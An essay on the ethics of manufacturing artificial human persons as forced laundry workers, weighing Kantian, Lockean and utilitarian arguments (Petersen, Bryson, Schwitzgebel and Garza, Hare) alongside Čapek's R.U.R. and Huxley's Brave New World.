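# The Ethics of Creating Artificial Humans as Slave Workers in Kantian and Utilitarian Thought

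## What would it mean to manufacture a person for forced labour?

The ethics of creating artificial humans as slave workers concerns whether it would be right to deliberately make beings with minds like ours and force them to work. Nobody can yet make such beings. The best-known answers come from utilitarianism and the ethics of Immanuel Kant. Utilitarians judge actions by the welfare that results, whereas Kant's ethics rules out certain ways of treating persons, however much welfare they might bring.

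Suppose a firm synthesises human-like DNA, grows bodies from it in tanks, and brings them out as healthy adults who can talk, reason, make plans and feel pain. The firm legally owns them. It houses and feeds them, works them twelve hours a day in an industrial laundry, and locks the doors. When a worker asks to leave, the firm tells her that it paid for her and that she would never have existed without it.

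### Humans, persons and slaves

Whether the firm can wrong this worker depends on what sort of being she is. Philosophers use "person" for a being with full moral standing, usually because it can reason, reflect on its desires and set its own ends, whereas "human" names a biological kind. The distinction goes back to John Locke, who in a chapter added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694 described a person, without mentioning species, as a thinking being that can recognise itself as the same self at different times. Steve Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* (2011) illustrates the distinction with ET, the alien from the film, who has no human DNA but would matter morally as much as we do. According to Petersen, most philosophers think that a person needs a complicated pattern of organisation, and that it does not matter what material carries the pattern.

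An artificial person is a person whom someone deliberately designed and brought into existence, out of living tissue or any other material. An artificial human is an artificial person made of human-like living tissue, such as the worker in the laundry. The qualifier "human-like" is needed because, as Petersen notes, belonging to the human species may require a certain evolutionary history, in which case the laundry workers would be no more human than ET is. That biological classification would not change their moral standing.

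Some people doubt that a designed thing could be a person. Petersen's students like to say that nothing so "programmed" could qualify. He reads a 2007 article by Steve Torrance as holding a more careful version of this view, on which a creature has moral standing only if its purposes are originally its own rather than a designer's. Petersen replies that human beings would fail this test if God designed them, and that it would be very odd for our moral standing to depend on whether creationism is false. Parents, too, are makers outside the child. The doubt looks weakest for artificial humans, since the firm could in principle make a molecule-for-molecule copy of somebody who has a mother and father, and it is hard to say what the copy would lack.

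Writers on this subject define slavery in different ways. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, uses the everyday definition, that slaves are people you own, though she is writing about machines that, in her view, nobody should describe as persons. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, says a slave must at least be someone whom others force to work against their will. Ownership and force usually go together, but a warlord can force people he does not claim to own, and the owner of a docile worker may never need to use force. A definition that covers both ideas is that slavery means holding someone as property, or under one's unchecked power, and making them work regardless of their will. Under this definition, a laundry worker who enjoys folding sheets is still a slave if the doors of the building would stay locked when she stopped enjoying it.

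Servitude is broader than forced labour, since a person can serve others willingly. Petersen uses "engineered servitude" to mean making and employing persons who, by design, want to do tasks that others find unpleasant. In 2007 he defended it only for non-human persons. He expected readers to find the human version repulsive, so he treated it as the main objection he had to answer. By 2011 he was imagining a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that builds persons to order, some from metal and plastic and some from flesh, and he argued that the material makes no moral difference. If he is right, arguments that philosophers first worked out for robots apply equally to artificial humans.

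### Three workers

People who disagree about manufactured workers are sometimes picturing different workers. One is the unwilling slave, who hates doing the laundry and would leave if she could. She is the kind of worker people normally think of when they hear the word "slavery".

In a variation of this case, the doors are still locked and she still wants to leave, but she has friends in the dormitory, sleeps well, sings in the evenings, and is on balance glad to be alive. Her life is worth living, meaning that it contains more good than bad for her. She is just as much a slave as before, but the fact that her life is worth living matters because of what the firm told her at the door. The firm can argue that she has lost nothing she would otherwise have had, since a free life was never on offer to her and the alternative was no life at all.

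The willing servant is different because the firm designs her from the first cell to enjoy the look and smell of clean linen as we enjoy a good dinner. She wants to do laundry and has no contrary desire, not even a buried one. Petersen defends making such workers on two conditions. The desire must be there from the start, because rewriting an existing person's desires is, he grants, plainly wrong. She must also be free to quit, even if she never does, because making her carry on after she had reasoned her way out of her love of laundry would be slavery.

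An argument about one of these workers is easy to misapply to another. The servant's enthusiasm does not justify a firm that locks people in, and an objection to the laundry based on its workers' misery would not apply if they were enjoying themselves.

The firm both creates the workers and uses them, and it could do either without the other. If the police freed the workers on the morning the tanks opened, the firm would have created people for slavery without using any of them. If instead the firm went bankrupt and a competitor took over the laundry and its workers, the competitor would be using people it had not created, so it could not claim that they owed it their existence.

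Creating a worker also raises a difficulty that using one does not. A firm that confines an existing worker overrides that worker's wishes, but when it begins to make a worker, there is nobody yet whose wishes it could override. Writers on the subject often give this difference little attention. Epoché Magazine's *Is it Morally Permissible to Create AI Androids Merely to Serve us?* (2024) speaks of "creating or using" such persons together, and includes the claim that creating persons only to serve our ends would be a way of using them as mere means. That may be true, but it needs further argument, because it is not obvious how anyone can use a person who does not exist yet. Petersen's definition likewise joins "building and employment", so a full defence of engineered servitude must show that both are permissible.

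### Two ways of judging the laundry

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most welfare, with everyone's welfare counted equally. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave it its classic form, in which welfare is happiness and the absence of suffering. A utilitarian judging the laundry considers its effects on everyone: the workers, with their exhaustion, fear and whatever pleasures they have; the owners, who profit; the customers, who get cheap clean sheets; and the ordinary laundry staff, who lose their jobs. She then compares the result with the firm's alternatives, including paying its workers and unlocking the doors. A worker's pain counts as much as a customer's equal pain, and her origin in a tank doesn't make it count for less. But in principle, a large enough gain to other people could outweigh it.

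Kant started from the standing of persons. His Formula of Humanity, published in 1785, requires us to treat humanity in any person always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant rational nature rather than the species, so Epoché Magazine restates the principle to cover non-human persons too. The principle allows people to use one another as means, as they do every day. In Petersen's example, a shopkeeper serves her customers' ends while they serve hers, and this is not wrong because each side respects the fact that the other has ends of her own. To use someone merely as a means is to use her for one's own purposes while disregarding that fact. An unwilling slave wants to leave the building, and the firm responds by locking the doors. A Kantian can condemn that without first finding out how many people benefit from the slave's work.

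Both theories probably condemn the laundry as it stands. The utilitarian objection is that it causes a great deal of misery and its main benefit is cheap linen. The theories can disagree when the benefits are much larger. Epoché Magazine's essay includes a case in which a thousand manufactured servants free billions of people from drudgery, so that those people can turn to science, philosophy, the arts and the repair of their institutions. Utilitarian reasoning may permit this scheme, or even demand it. The Kantian objection to using the thousand servants is equally strong however many people benefit.

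If the servants in the laundry are willing, free to leave and happier for being there, a utilitarian has much less to object to. A Kantian still has to ask whether someone who makes a person to order, for a job, has respected her as a being with ends of her own. The answer is not obvious, and Petersen thinks it could be yes.

### From the robot factory to the present debate

The laundry has a precedent in Karel Čapek's (1923) *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the English version of a play that opened in Prague in 1921. The play describes an island factory that makes workers out of artificial living matter. The factory mixes paste for a thousand Robots at a time in a kneading trough, has vats for livers and brains, and spins nerves and veins by the mile. A Robot costs $150, including clothes, and the best last about twenty years. When Helena Glory, a visitor from a league that hopes to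 liberate the Robots, says that her town council engaged some as street-sweepers, the general manager corrects her, saying that the council bought them.

Čapek's robots had no cogwheels and came into being "by a chemical path". His 1935 newspaper column *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, which appeared in English translation in 1996, protests against the idea of robots as metal machines, which is how most people now picture them. In a 1933 account, reprinted in English in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Čapek recalls that he had thought of calling his workers *Laboři* but found it a bit literal. His brother Josef, who was painting with a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them *Roboti*. The Czech word *robota* means forced labour of the kind that serfs did, and The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* traces it to a Slavic root meaning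 "slave".

The managers in the play argue that Robots are not people. They say that Robots have no will and no soul, and that paying them would be pointless because there is nothing they want to buy. But now and then a Robot throws down what it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the Robot to the stamping mill, while Helena thinks it is a sign of a soul. The factory's physiologist is also fitting Robots with pain nerves "for industrial reasons", so that they will stop breaking their fingers in the machinery. A utilitarian has to count this pain as soon as Robots can feel it, whether or not they have a will. For a Kantian, more depends on whether the managers are right that Robots have no will. They turn out to be wrong when a Robot called Radius announces that he wants no master, and he goes on to lead a revolt that kills almost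 all of mankind.

The general manager has another argument, which doesn't depend on Robots lacking souls. He promises that within ten years goods will be practically free, poverty will be gone, and no human being will have to work to survive. This is a one-sided appeal to welfare, since he leaves out the welfare of the Robots.

Čapek's rebels are unwilling slaves, whereas the rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) shape their workers' desires so that they like their work. The state breeds a low caste, the Deltas, for menial labour. In one scene, nurses let eight-month-old Delta babies crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off sirens and alarm bells and run a mild electric shock through the floor. After two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The official in charge says that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to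 do".

Petersen accepts the Deltas in *Brave New World* as a fair example of engineered human servitude, depending on the details, but the nursery scene fits rather badly. The babies gurgle with pleasure at the roses before the sirens start, so the nurses are destroying a liking the children already have. This is closer to rewriting an existing person, which Petersen condemns, than to creating someone with a desire present from the beginning. The embryos intended for the tropics come nearer to his case, because they already have a horror of cold when they leave their bottles. Disgust at the nursery may be disgust at the shocks, so it is weak evidence about the ethics of creating willing servants.

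In 2006 Mark Walker published an online essay about the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny that could be built to find satisfaction only in looking after your particular children. Walker called it a "happy slave" and held that its makers had robbed it of the ability to choose and carry out a life plan of its own. Petersen, writing the following year, knew of no other philosophically informed discussion devoted to the subject. He reported that everyone who had touched on it thought such servitude would be a new form of slavery, and he argued against that view.

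Bryson would avoid the problem by refusing to class robots as persons, but that option is not available for the people in the laundry. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that people who create such beings would probably owe them more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents do their children. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, has since returned to the dispute between Walker and Petersen and takes a position close to Walker's. He argues that designing a being with moral status to be a willing servant violates its autonomy, meaning its government of itself by ends and desires that are properly its own.

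## Does having made a person give the maker a claim on them?

When the worker in the laundry asks to leave, the firm replies that it paid for her and that she would never have existed without it. Both statements are true, and the firm evidently thinks they weaken her case. They might do so in more than one way. Perhaps a manufactured person counts for less than a born one. Perhaps she counts as much, but owes the firm her labour in return for her life. Or perhaps the firm owns her because it made her, as a potter owns a pot.

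### Origin and moral standing

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defend the equal standing of made persons in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them, and that there could be artificial beings who do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. If both premises are true, there could be artificial beings who deserve much the same consideration as we do. Schwitzgebel and Garza use the term "artificial intelligence" broadly, to include artificially grown biological systems.

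The premise about relevant differences is hard to reject, since without it moral standing could vary for no reason. It requires anyone who wants to treat two beings differently to say what the difference is and why it matters. People who oppose racial discrimination make the same demand. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open which differences are relevant because they think the argument works on several theories. For a Kantian, the important capacities would be rational ones, and for a utilitarian, the capacities for pleasure and pain. The laundry worker has all of these, so the firm cannot use either theory to lower her standing. It would have to maintain that being made is itself a relevant difference.

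Schwitzgebel and Garza propose instead that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral standing. A being's material and history matter only if they affect how it thinks, feels or relates to others. They imagine a society in which some members were built from raw materials as infants, though neither they nor their friends know it. Discovering the truth about a neighbour would be no reason to stop treating her as an equal.

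They also argue that replacing a damaged part of someone's brain with an artificial part that does the same job would not reduce her rights, and that a surgeon could in principle repeat the operation until nothing of the original was left. The argument assumes that consciousness would survive every replacement, which some philosophers doubt. There seems to be much less reason for doubt if the new parts are living nerve cells, as they would be in an artificial human.

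The firm might appeal to its relationship with the worker as her maker, since Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that relationships may matter directly. But that relationship could at most change what the firm and the worker owe each other. It would not give customers or the police any reason to take her less seriously than they take anyone else.

The main opposing view, in Torrance's article, is that only organic beings can be persons. Petersen distinguishes three possible meanings of "organic" there: carbon-based; autopoietic, meaning able to organise and maintain itself, as a body does when it heals; or having purposes that did not come from a designer. An artificial human is carbon-based and her body maintains itself, so only the requirement about purposes could exclude her.

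A defender of that requirement could answer Petersen's point about divine design by saying that a god gives creatures their purposes in a way that an engineer cannot. But she would then have to explain what the engineer's way lacks, and design alone would no longer be disqualifying. Petersen also points to Labrador retrievers, which breeders selected to enjoy fetching. Anyone who has spent time with one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch and benefits from it. We didn't choose our appetite for food either. The retriever is good evidence that a creature can really have a desire that came from a designer. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, which dogs may not have.

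Torrance states the view more narrowly than the version Petersen attacks. In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, he applies it to humanoids that run on current computational technology. He suggests that such machines are unlikely to be sentient, and that without sentience they could not reason with the empathy that moral agency requires. On this view, sentience depends on biologically based self-organisation. He adds that the view may be wrong. This is an objection to computers, and it does not apply to a woman with a working nervous system. Petersen notes that Torrance accepts the possibility of making people from custom-built DNA. Later, in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) tied moral status closely to the ability to consciously experience satisfaction or suffering, and the laundry worker experiences both.

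### The debt of existence

Even if the worker has full moral standing, the firm can still say that she is in its debt for making her. Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate this reasoning with a robot that has a human-like mind, costs $1,000 to build and needs $10 a month in maintenance. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner calls it an ingrate and tells it to be thankful for the time it has had.

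People sometimes defend humane meat in the same way. A steer grazes happily for a few years before the rancher kills it, and the rancher would not have bred it without planning to kill it. If the steer could not have had this life without the slaughter, and the two together are good for it, it may seem to have no complaint. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for cattle, but they reject it for beings like us and use the following case to show why.

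Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. Nobody else can easily take him in, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Their willingness to keep paying was a condition of his existence, and he had eight good years that he would not otherwise have had.

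What the parents do is clearly monstrous, but their reasoning has the same structure as the firm's. Both argue that the maker may do as it likes because the person would not exist without an arrangement that suited the maker, and her life has been good on the whole. The firm only makes its worker do laundry, which is certainly less bad than killing her. But if that reasoning were sound, it would also justify killing her once she had lived long enough to have had a good life overall. The firm therefore needs another argument to explain why it may make her do laundry but may not kill her.

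The firm planned the work from the start, whereas Ana and Vijay changed their minds, but this difference does not seem to give the firm a better claim. In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke repeats a story from a history of Peru about men who fathered children with captive women, fed the children well until they were about thirteen, and then ate them. Whether or not this ever happened, the children in the story existed because their fathers planned to eat them, and nobody would think the plan gave the fathers a right to do so.

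Schwitzgebel and Garza do not explain in detail why a maker cannot demand repayment for having created someone. They rely on the case, and on the idea that deciding to have a child gives parents a responsibility they cannot later cancel. Part of the explanation may be that debts normally arise when a borrower agrees to repay, or at least accepts something knowing that it has a price. The worker agreed to nothing, and she did not exist to accept an offer before the firm made her.

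Kant drew a similar conclusion about children in the *Doctrine of Right*, the part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with law and rights. Once children are grown, their parents cannot claim back the cost of raising them. Parents can appeal to gratitude, but he classes gratitude as a duty of virtue, so it is not a legal debt. The worker who sings in the dormitory and is glad to be alive might well feel grateful to someone, but that would not oblige her to work twelve hours a day behind a locked door.

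The firm also never says how much labour would settle the debt, and if the debt is for her existence, it is not clear that any amount could. A debtor who can never settle her debt, and whose creditor can demand any work at any time, is very close to being a slave.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a maker owes the person it creates more than it would owe a stranger. In their view, anyone who deliberately creates a person must support her, or at least start her off with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. A maker who can choose her characteristics must also avoid any that would doom her to pointless misery. They say that people who buy and activate such a being, or take one over from somebody else, have similar duties, so the competitor that acquires a bankrupt laundry would have duties to the workers it took over.

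They consider several familiar relationships as models for these duties. Employment is usually too weak a model, although it could fit a being who can already support itself and enters the relationship willingly. Parenthood is closer, but it fits less well when the new being has mature judgement from the start, as the laundry workers do. The relation between a god and its creatures may be the best match where the maker has profound control over someone's mind and surroundings. The firm might be able to decide how cheerful a worker is by default, which few parents could do for a daughter, and this makes it more responsible for how the worker's life goes than parents are for their child's.

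Cholbi, in *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, goes much further. He argues that procreation places a person, without her authorisation, in genetic, material and family circumstances that determine which lives will be open to her. He compares this to forcing someone into a marriage, and concludes that all parents wrong their children and owe them compensation. On his account, the firm would owe compensation to the person it made. If anything, its position is worse than that of ordinary parents, because it selects the person's starting conditions for its own convenience, while parents leave most of them to chance. Many people will refuse to believe that every parent has wronged somebody, and it is hard to say whether creating someone can wrong them. Schwitzgebel and Garza's more modest claim doesn't depend on the answer, just as a driver who gives a stranger a lift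 into the desert is responsible for getting him out again even if there was nothing wrong with offering the lift.

### Locke and the skilled engineer

Instead of claiming that the worker owes it a debt, the firm may claim to own her because it paid to make her, which assumes the point in dispute. Paying for DNA, tanks and nutrients makes the firm the owner of those materials, but does not establish that it owns the resulting person. A statute that listed her as property would not settle the moral question either. Many statutes once listed human beings as property, and Schwitzgebel and Garza regard the appeal to legal ownership as about equally odious in both cases.

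A better argument for the firm is that people own what they make. Locke faced a version of it in the seventeenth century. His opponent, Sir Robert Filmer, defended absolute monarchy by deriving the power of kings from the power of fathers over their children, which he thought was originally unlimited. Filmer said little about why begetting a child should confer such power, so Locke supplied a reason he had heard from others, that fathers give their children life.

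Locke first answers that someone who gives a thing does not always have a right to take it back. He then denies that fathers give life at all. To give life, he says, is to frame a living creature, fashion its parts, fit them to their uses and put a living soul into it, and no father does this. Anatomists spend their lives on dissection and still admit that they do not understand how the body works, so a ploughman who begets a child can hardly claim to have designed it. Usually he is not even thinking about a child at the time. Locke challenges anyone who believes himself an artist at this work to list the parts he has made, explain how they think and reason, and mend them when they go wrong. Only God could do this. But Locke also says that anyone who could "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", where "pretence" means a claim.

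That concession is awkward when the maker is an engineer. If a firm copies human-like DNA and lets development take its course, without knowing how the resulting brain thinks, it is in roughly the ploughman's position. But a firm that understood every part of the worker and could repair any of them would pass Locke's test. A sufficiently skilled manufacturer would therefore seem to escape this particular argument, and its claim to its workers would seem stronger the more completely it had designed them. This result is unwelcome because it is hard to believe that people have fewer rights when somebody understands them better.

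Robert Nozick and other philosophers had already objected that Locke's argument is weak even for ordinary parents. Locke thought that people acquire property by labouring on things that nobody else has a claim to. But farmers own their trees without understanding how trees grow, so it is unclear why similar ignorance should prevent parents from owning their children. Locke also can't reply that nobody can own a human being, because he believed that God owns all of us.

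Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, argues that this complaint misreads Locke, who distinguished creation from production. A creator gives a thing its nature, and so settles how others may use it. A producer only rearranges what already exists, and any rights he gains by it are subject to rules he did not make. Parents are not creators, so they lack God's unlimited authority, but farmers do not create their trees either, and they can own them. On this reading, parents cannot own their children for a separate reason, which is equality. Property exists so that equals can each use the earth without wronging the rest. Beings with rational faculties are among those equals, and were not made for one another's use. Property is supposed to serve them, so none of them can belong to another, even to one who has in some sense made them.

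In a footnote, Franklin-Hall asks whether we would gain a creator's rights if biotechnology or AI one day let us decide what a rational being's nature would be. He suggests Locke might have replied that anything we make belongs to God, because we are God's workmanship ourselves. But he admits that this reply would make Locke's remarks about the ignorance of parents largely unnecessary to his argument.

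Locke's point about equality supports the worker better, because it doesn't depend on how much the engineer knows. If the worker is rational, she is an equal. But Locke inferred this equality from God's purposes in giving human beings their faculties, so a reader who does not share his religion will want another basis for it. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument could provide one, and so could Kant's account of parents and children.

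### Kant on bringing someone into the world

In section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant argues that parents have obligations to their child because they have brought a person, a being with freedom, into the world without his consent and on their own initiative. They must make him content with his condition as far as they can, and he has a right to their care until he can support himself. He has this right from birth, without any contract. Kant adds that parents cannot regard a child as something they have manufactured, because a free being cannot be anyone's product in that sense. So they may not destroy him as if he were their property, or abandon him to chance.

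The arguments for a duty of care and against ownership both apply to a manufacturer of people. The duty of care arises because the person made did not consent to being made. It applies to the firm at least as clearly as to parents, since the firm creates people deliberately and many parents never meant to have a child. The child's freedom rules out owning him, however he came into the world. A firm could therefore look after its workers very well and still have no right to own them. It might even reduce the cost of their care by engineering them to be content with very little, but that might not satisfy the duty of care and would not make them property.

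Kant's account also limits how long the firm's authority could last. Parents may direct a child's upbringing until he can support himself. He then becomes his own master, without anyone having to release him. The laundry workers can already talk, reason and plan when they leave the tank. They would presumably need money, somewhere to live and a good deal of instruction about the world, which the firm would have to provide, but its authority over them would expire within weeks or months.

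After that, the maker could offer them jobs. Kant allows a household to hire servants by contract if the contract is for a limited time and either side can end it. He holds that a contract to give up one's whole freedom is void, since it would abolish the person who was supposed to keep it. He also says that even the children of someone enslaved for a crime are born free because they have broken no law, and a newly made worker has broken no law either.

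Some of what Kant says about households is less helpful to her. He thinks that parents may bring back a runaway child, and a master a runaway servant, much as an owner recovers a stray animal. A lawyer for the firm could cite this in its favor. But Kant denies that this right amounts to ownership. Parents cannot transfer their right over a child to anyone else, so the trade in workers would be impossible. A master may use his servants only within the limits of their contract, and the servants have a say in whether he has overstepped them. Most readers today would reject the power of recapture anyway, at least over adults.

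The firm could also use Kant to argue that the worker isn't free. Kant says that we cannot think of a free being as the product of a merely physical process, and the worker's production was physical from beginning to end. But the same reasoning would count against everyone who began as a fertilised egg. Kant concedes that we cannot understand how even God could create free beings, since their maker would seem to have fixed all their future actions in advance. In his view, we know that we are free because we recognise moral demands on us, not because we can explain how freedom came about. If the worker also recognises such demands, as when she loses a night's sleep to keep a promise to a friend, we have as much reason to think she is free as we have for anyone else.

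### Artefacts that nobody could wrong

Bryson thinks we unquestionably own robots, since we design, manufacture and operate them and determine their goals. By the "slaves" of her title she means servants we own, and her case for owning them depends on there being no person in the machine. It is natural to own robots for the same reason it is natural to own dishwashers. She concludes that it would be wrong to build robots to which we would have the same obligations as to persons.

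This gives builders an unusual obligation to make sure that the eventual owners have no obligations to their machines. Bryson says a robot's memories should be continuously backed up elsewhere, and its body should be mass-produced and easy to replace. It might detect and report damage, but there is no reason to make it suffer. Nobody should ever have to hesitate between rescuing a robot and a human from a burning building.

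An artificial human would fail all these tests. The firm cannot restore a dead laundry worker from a copy, she feels pain, and a firefighter who found her in a burning building beside one of the firm's customers would have good reason to hesitate over whom to save. The physiologist in Čapek's play, who gives the robots pain nerves, does what Bryson tells builders not to do. She would advise the firm not to make artificial humans and to buy better washing machines instead.

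Schwitzgebel and Garza say that designers should avoid making beings whose moral status is unclear. This rule is more permissive than Bryson's because it allows designers to make beings who are clearly persons, provided they accept the responsibilities. Bryson's rule forbids this, but the reasons she gives in *Robots Should Be Slaves* do not fully support her stricter position, which she says she has argued for elsewhere. Her main worries in that paper are that people will waste time and affection on machines that cannot return it, and that companies and armies will blame machines for human decisions. Affection for a real person is not wasted in this way. If it is permissible to have children, it is not obvious that making a person by other means, and then treating her properly, is wrong.

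The case against creating the laundry workers is easier to make, because the firm has no wish to treat them properly. Balistreri (2024) asks in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* why anyone would want to build a machine that was a person. The most obvious reason is to have someone do our chores and grant our requests, but we have no right to exploit a machine if it is a person. He considers whether people might want artificial persons as children instead, and suspects that most would still prefer human children.

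The firm wanted labour it could command, not a family, and a person is the wrong thing to make for that purpose.

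## How does a utilitarian weigh the gains and losses of forced labour?

Suppose the firm has made its workers anyway, and the owners must decide whether to keep them locked in the laundry. A utilitarian compares what would happen if the workers carried on as they are with what would happen if the firm unlocked the doors and paid whoever stayed. Whether a new life counts as a benefit matters only when somebody is deciding whether to create one. She can ignore that benefit here because the workers have already been created, whichever option the firm picks.

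It does little to help the firm's case that the worker who sings in the evenings is glad to be alive, because she would presumably be glad if she were free too. The firm has to show that confining her makes the world better than releasing her would.

### Adding up the losses and gains

A utilitarian can't exclude an owner's profit because of how he made it, and owners may want more than profit. In *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (2013), an online discussion, a doctoral student posting as natcphd quotes John Stuart Mill's view that American slaveholders valued slavery less for its output than for the prestige and political power it gave them. A utilitarian must count those satisfactions too, unless she follows utilitarians such as John Harsanyi, who excluded pleasures that depend on malice. Owners also expect to keep what they have bought. Someone who lawfully bought ten workers last week loses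 his money if the police free them, and Bentham thought that security of property mattered a great deal to happiness. Rosen (2005) discusses critics who complain that Bentham never reconciled this view with his concern for equality.

The worker has more to lose. John Wesley's *Thoughts Upon Slavery* (1774) gives a useful list of the losses. Her service never ends unless her master agrees to end it. He can punish her more or less as he likes, and the law may only fine him if he maims her. Whatever she acquires belongs to him, he can sell her as he sells his cows and horses, and her children inherit her condition. Several of these conditions reduce her welfare even when he isn't mistreating her, because a worker whose master may beat her at any time has reason to be afraid even when he is in a good mood.

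*An Economic Analysis of Slavery* begins from the usual model of a free worker, who keeps working until another hour's pay is worth no more to her than the leisure she would give up for it. Suppose the going wage in laundries is $15 an hour, which is also what an hour of her work is worth to customers, and she would choose to stop after seven hours. She values resting in the eighth hour at $18, and as she tires this rises to $23, $28, $34 and $40 for the next four. If the firm forces her to work twelve hours, she gives up rest worth $143 to her in the last five and produces work worth $75. Even measured only in money, her loss exceeds everyone else's gain by $68.

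She would have worked the first seven hours anyway, so forcing her to work those hours mainly changes who gets the $105. The firm spends $25 on her food and bed and keeps $80. This only transfers money, but it probably causes a large loss of welfare, because an extra dollar usually does less for someone the more dollars they already have. In a simple model, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The worker's income falls from $105 a day to $25, so she loses about two doublings. An owner who already has $2,000 a day and receives the $80 gains about one eighteenth of a doubling. On these assumptions, she loses about 37 times as much welfare as he gains.

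The firm might instead pass the savings on to its customers. If eighty people who each live on $105 a day save a dollar each, their combined gain is roughly half her loss. If they each live on $40 a day, it is more than her loss. Taking her wages can therefore increase total welfare, provided the people who benefit are much poorer than she would have been. But a utilitarian would also compare this with taking the $80 from the owner. That would help the same eighty customers, and his loss would be about one seventeenth of a doubling.

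One participant in the online discussion argues that force is a sign of net loss, since an owner who gained more than his slave lost could compensate her and avoid the fight. But an owner who could afford to compensate her may prefer to keep the money. Another participant, DanielLC, makes a better argument. If the value of a job outweighs the burden on the person doing it, an employer will hire people to do it after abolition. The jobs that disappear will be those so unpleasant that no wage worth paying would attract anyone, and most of those should not be done, so abolition would give up very little of value. This argument depends on the assumptions that freed workers can find employers and that what customers will pay is a fair guide to how much good the work does. Both can fail in a very poor country.

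### Juba and Camaica

In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), R. M. Hare built an example around such a country to answer critics who said utilitarianism must be a bad theory because it would approve of slavery if slavery produced enough welfare. Hare was a utilitarian who had done forced labour himself, as a prisoner of war on the Burma railway.

Hare imagined two neighbouring islands, Juba and Camaica. In Clark's summary (*Slaves and Citizens*, 1985), a benevolent elite runs long-established slave plantations on Juba for the good of everyone there, without cruel or unusual punishments. The people of Camaica are free but very poor, and they regularly try to get to Juba to become slaves. The Jubans are still slaves by Hare's definition, because they have no part in making the laws that fix whatever rights they have and no right of appeal against their owners.

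Hare conceded that it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba, if things were as he described. His concession covers only keeping an institution that already exists, and natcphd points out that a case for keeping slavery is different from a case for introducing it. The example also depends on abolition leaving Juba much worse off. Clark notes that Camaica is poor because of inefficient government, so the example doesn't show that freedom made the Camaicans poor. If the Juban elite could free the slaves and go on running the plantations competently, a utilitarian would tell them to do it.

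Hare then denied that we can learn much about the world from the example. He thought that, given what people are like, masters would be unlikely to treat their slaves humanely, and owning people would gradually corrupt the masters' moral sense until any advantage was gone. He held that slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery. He accepted that a utilitarian can't establish this by reasoning alone and has to look at history.

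Hare answered the worry that this makes our opposition to slavery too tentative by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In ordinary life we rely on fairly simple principles, such as that nobody may own another person, and we hold them firmly enough to feel revulsion at the thought of breaking them. At what he called the critical level, we use utility to judge which principles it would be best for people to have. People who calculated the utilities afresh each time would do it badly, because they would have too little time and information and would tend to favour themselves. So a good utilitarian education produces people who rule out owning slaves without calculating the utilities first.

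The two levels also give Hare a reply to critics who use Juba against him. A realistic version of the example would include corrupt overseers and frightened slaves, and utilitarianism would condemn it. If the critic insists on leaving them out, our horror at the result is weak evidence against the theory, because we developed that horror in response to a world where slavery comes with such overseers. This reply is a little convenient, since it discounts the intuition exactly where it would count against utilitarianism. But Hare explains why the intuition might be unreliable there, and he admits that utilitarianism could then favour slavery.

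Hare thought his utilitarianism did justice to Kant, who required people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. According to *Richard M Hare*, a profile on a website about utilitarianism, Hare believed that this requirement leads to utilitarian conclusions if we read it broadly and set aside Kant's own examples. A master who judges that he may keep slaves must be ready to say the same about a case in which he is the slave. Natcphd finds a corresponding argument in the 1979 article, that slavery treats the equal interests of free and enslaved people unequally. This argument works against most actual slaveholders, but in Juba, by hypothesis, the elite gave the slaves' interests full weight and slavery still came out ahead, so Hare has to rely there on the facts about misery.

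### Which harms survive manufacture?

A firm that can design people can change some of those facts. In 2014 Mark Gubrud asked, in the same online discussion, whether drugs, surgery or genetic engineering might make slaves happy and so maximise utility. The firm might have a more modest aim and build its next batch of laundry workers to tolerate the work, so that heat, noise and repetition bother them very little. They would not love the work, and some of them would leave if they could.

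Artificial humans are grown in tanks, so enslaving them does not require the violence of capture, one of the largest harms in any utilitarian account of historical slavery. Slave traders forced about twelve and a half million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the way.

Slavery also broke up families. A new worker has no mother or husband to be separated from, but after a year she has a friend in the next bunk, or a lover, and the firm can sell either of them. The firm could prevent the grief by designing workers who form no attachments, but they would then lack most of what made life in the dormitory bearable.

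A utilitarian would also count the fear that slavery causes among free people. Those who live near a slave market have some reason to worry about being sold there. In 1841 two men lured Solomon Northup, a free Black musician from New York, to Washington, where he was drugged and sold into slavery. A law that allowed only the enslavement of manufactured people might not remove this fear, because an artificial human, unlike a metal robot, looks like anyone else. A kidnapper could sell a born person as a manufactured one, and a victim without papers would find it hard to prove that she was born. The firm could brand or tattoo its products to lower the risk, but the mark would also make escape harder and expose the workers to contempt.

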